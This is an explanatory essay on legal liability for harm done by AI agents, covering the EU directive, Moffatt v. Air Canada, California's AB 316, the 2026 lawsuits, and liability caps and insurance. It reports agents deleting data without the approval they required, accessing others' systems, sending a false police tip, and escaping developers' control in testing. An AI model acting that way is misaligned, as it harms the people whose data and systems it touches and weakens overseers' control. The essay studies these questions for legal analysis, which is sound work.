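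These rules suit some agent failures well. If an agent sold to consumers deletes someone's family photographs without the approval its settings require, the owner would not need to find out which engineer made the mistake. The rules are harder to apply when an agent merely makes a bad choice. People may not be entitled to expect perfect judgement from it, and a court may ask whether the developer could reasonably have added a safeguard, much as it would in a negligence case.

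The directive's main limit is that only natural persons can claim. Lost data counts only if its owner did not use it for professional purposes. Companies such as PocketOS and Hugging Face would therefore get nothing. A traveller who lost a morning at a rental desk would also get nothing, because delay is neither an injury nor damage to property or data. A deployer that gave an agent too much access is not usually the product's manufacturer, so the victim would still have to sue the deployer for negligence.

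Manufacturers can also escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough to reveal the defect, which could matter for unpredictable agents. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude this defence while Germany keeps it, so a manufacturer could be liable for the same agent in Finland but not in Germany.

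EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market from that date. In late summer, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so and that twelve others had draft laws. It knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany published its act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026).

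Other countries looked likely to be late. Sweden's government proposed a start date of 1 January 2027, and a parliamentary committee backed the bill in November, as reported in Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Ireland's government had promised to meet the deadline but had published no draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The delays matter because a directive generally creates no duties for private companies until a country puts it into national law.

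In the United States, courts have not settled whether AI software is a product. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a federal court in Florida let claims over a chatbot's design proceed in May 2025. The parties settled before the court reached the merits. In December 2025, a federal court in New York held in a gambling case that the state's product liability law requires physical injury. A similar rule would defeat most claims over deleted data.

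### Blaming the agent

Some writers fear a "responsibility gap", a term the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004, in which nobody is responsible for what an agent does. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) explains the reasoning. Neither the developer nor the user who assigned the task can predict what the agent will do, and the agent has no legal personality. Krook is writing about criminal law, where many offences require intent. The gap is narrower in negligence, because a company can be negligent without intending or predicting the particular act.

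In a paper summarised in Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own*, Daniel Gervais and John Nay argue that an agent's autonomy need not create a gap in civil law either. Courts already attribute intent to corporations, which have no minds, and hold employers responsible for their employees' conduct. Gervais and Nay think courts could attribute an agent's conduct to a developer, deployer or user in much the same way. They propose five factors for deciding when to treat the conduct as intentional, including how far the agent departed from its instructions and whether it persisted despite obstacles. No court has adopted these factors as a test.

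The best-known ruling on the subject is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto after a grandmother's death. A chatbot on Air Canada's website said customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of getting their ticket, but according to another page on the site, the policy did not apply after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, and the airline then refused a refund.

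The tribunal found that Air Canada had made a negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed Moffatt, its customer, a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal said this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission". Later accounts, including one that the California Senate committee quotes, attribute the phrase "separate legal entity" to Air Canada, but it is the tribunal's wording.

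The airline had to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. The decision is a weak precedent. The legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada produced no evidence about how the chatbot worked, and the tribunal did not have to divide responsibility between a deployer and its software suppliers. The case is still a useful example of a company being held liable to a customer for an automated system.

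California has written a similar principle into law. Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, added by Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316) and in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The law was pre-emptive, since the Senate committee knew of no defendant who had ever won with that argument.

The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill might stop defendants from presenting any evidence about the AI. According to a bill analysis from the California Legislature (2025), lawmakers amended it in September 2025 to clarify that defendants can still dispute causation or foreseeability and argue that someone else was partly at fault.

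Courts would have to distinguish between two similar defenses. The shop could not argue that the agent acted by itself, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen an agent doing such a thing, and the evidence for both would be much the same. AB 316 also does not address companies whose systems merely carried out the agent's command. A hosting company might argue that the section does not apply to it because it did not develop, modify or use the AI.

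### The lawsuits of 2026

No judgment or settlement over damage caused by an AI agent was known from 2026 as of early December, though a private settlement could have gone unreported. Live Science reported that PocketOS's founder contacted lawyers in April, but the company is not known to have sued.

Two cases filed in November may produce the first rulings, though neither is an ordinary negligence claim. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance (harm to a community or a large number of people). The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and let agents access other people's systems. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state also says in its complaint that OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court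 has ruled on any of this. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson said that the suit singles out one company over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified.

California is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each of the two named defendants would owe $200,000, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices, which could cost it far more.

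Four campaign groups are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites reported incidents, such as a false tip an agent sent to Philadelphia's police. The groups want court orders against the companies rather than compensation, so a victory would not repay anyone whose systems an agent had damaged.

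### How contracts and insurance move the loss

Contracts often decide who pays, even if a court could determine who was at fault. Many suppliers limit what a customer can recover from them, for example to the fees paid over the previous year. Some also require an indemnity, a promise by the customer to cover the supplier's costs if a third party sues.

Suppose the shop loses $500,000 when the agent erases its orders. A court would assign 40 per cent of the fault to the shop, 35 per cent to the hosting company and 25 per cent to the agent developer. Both suppliers have capped their liability at a year's fees, which are $12,000 for hosting and $2,400 for the agent. The shop's insurance pays up to $250,000.

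| Who pays | Fault alone | With the caps | With the caps and insurance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Shop | $200,000 | $485,600 | $235,600 |
| Hosting company | $175,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Agent developer | $125,000 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Shop's insurer | – | – | $250,000 |

The caps move $285,600 from the suppliers to the shop. If the policy excludes losses caused by AI, the shop must again pay $485,600. The model developer does not appear because the shop has no contract with it. The agent developer might try to recover its $2,400 from the model developer, but their contract may also contain a cap.

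A liability cap binds only the people who agreed to it. The shop's customers could sue the hosting company despite the shop's contract, if they could show a duty and a recoverable loss. If the shop had promised an indemnity, the hosting company could then seek reimbursement from the shop. Courts in many places refuse to enforce caps for deliberate or extreme misconduct, and the EU directive bars manufacturers from using contracts to limit what they owe to injured people.

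AB 316 makes these clauses more important for deployers. Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense* says that even a deployer with little insight into how the model worked can't blame the AI's autonomy, and suggests reviewing indemnities and liability caps in supplier contracts. A large bank may be able to negotiate better terms, but a shop that buys a monthly subscription usually has to accept the standard ones.

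Insurance can spread a loss that would ruin one company, and an insurer that covers agents has a reason to ask about tokens and backups before it sells a policy. A policy that excludes agents provides neither benefit. Some losses may also be too large for any insurer. According to the four groups' complaint, Anthropic told investors in November that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. That warning is about losses far larger than a deleted customer database.

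### Whether liability would make companies more careful

Even partial liability can change a company's decision. In the earlier example, a company skipped a $40,000 precaution that would have prevented $80,000 in expected losses, because it bore only 30 per cent of those losses and its customers bore the rest. It would have paid for the precaution if it had borne half. Courts would raise its share to half by making it compensate customers for about 29 per cent of their losses, since 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.29 is roughly 0.5.

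Even 29 per cent may be hard to reach. If half of the victims find out what caused their loss, half of those sue, and half of those who sue win full compensation, the company pays for 12.5 per cent of its customers' losses. Its share of the total loss rises from 30 to about 39 per cent, so the precaution saves it only $31,000 and it still has no financial reason to spend $40,000.

Each step in that chain is an obstacle. Companies seldom publish enough for outsiders to identify the cause of an agent failure. The rule on causation can also protect a company that repeatedly skips precautions, if each would have cut the risk by less than half. Many losses are too small to justify a lawyer. Moffatt, who did not have a lawyer, was awarded C$812.02 about 15 months after first requesting a refund. If an agent costs 1,000 customers $200 each, they lose $200,000 in total, but few would sue alone. Collective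 lawsuits and cases brought by state officials can help, although they tend to concern large companies and famous incidents.

A start-up with few assets can also cause far more damage than it can pay for. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers charged careless companies more. Italy has taken a smaller step. According to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*, its Decree 160/2026, in force since 30 September, lets people harmed by AI systems sue the responsible company's liability insurer directly. That right does not help when the company has no insurance or the policy excludes AI.

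Some lawyers would go further and apply strict liability to companies that use agents, so that the companies pay for harm even if they were careful. Courts would then not need to estimate B and P. Companies would also have a reason to use fewer agents where the risk remains high despite reasonable care, which negligence law does not give them. Krook proposes strict criminal liability for users whose agents cause commonly known kinds of harm. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability could discourage companies from using agents at all if they had no practical way to manage or insure the risk. Strict liability would not solve the problems of small claims or insolvent companies either.

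The EU withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, describes renewed calls for such a law after the year's incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that members of the European Parliament disagree about reviving the directive.

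Easier access to evidence would probably help victims more than a change in the standard of care, because under either kind of liability they have to show what happened. Germany's new act lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Suppliers and other third parties may also have to disclose documents, but their refusal does not trigger the presumption. Italy's decree also provides for disclosure, and for a presumption of causation that the defendant can rebut.

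Courts can do something similar without a new law. When Air Canada produced no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, the tribunal assumed that the missing evidence would not have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure. If courts treated missing agent logs the same way, a company that deleted its logs could no longer count on the victim being unable to prove the cause.
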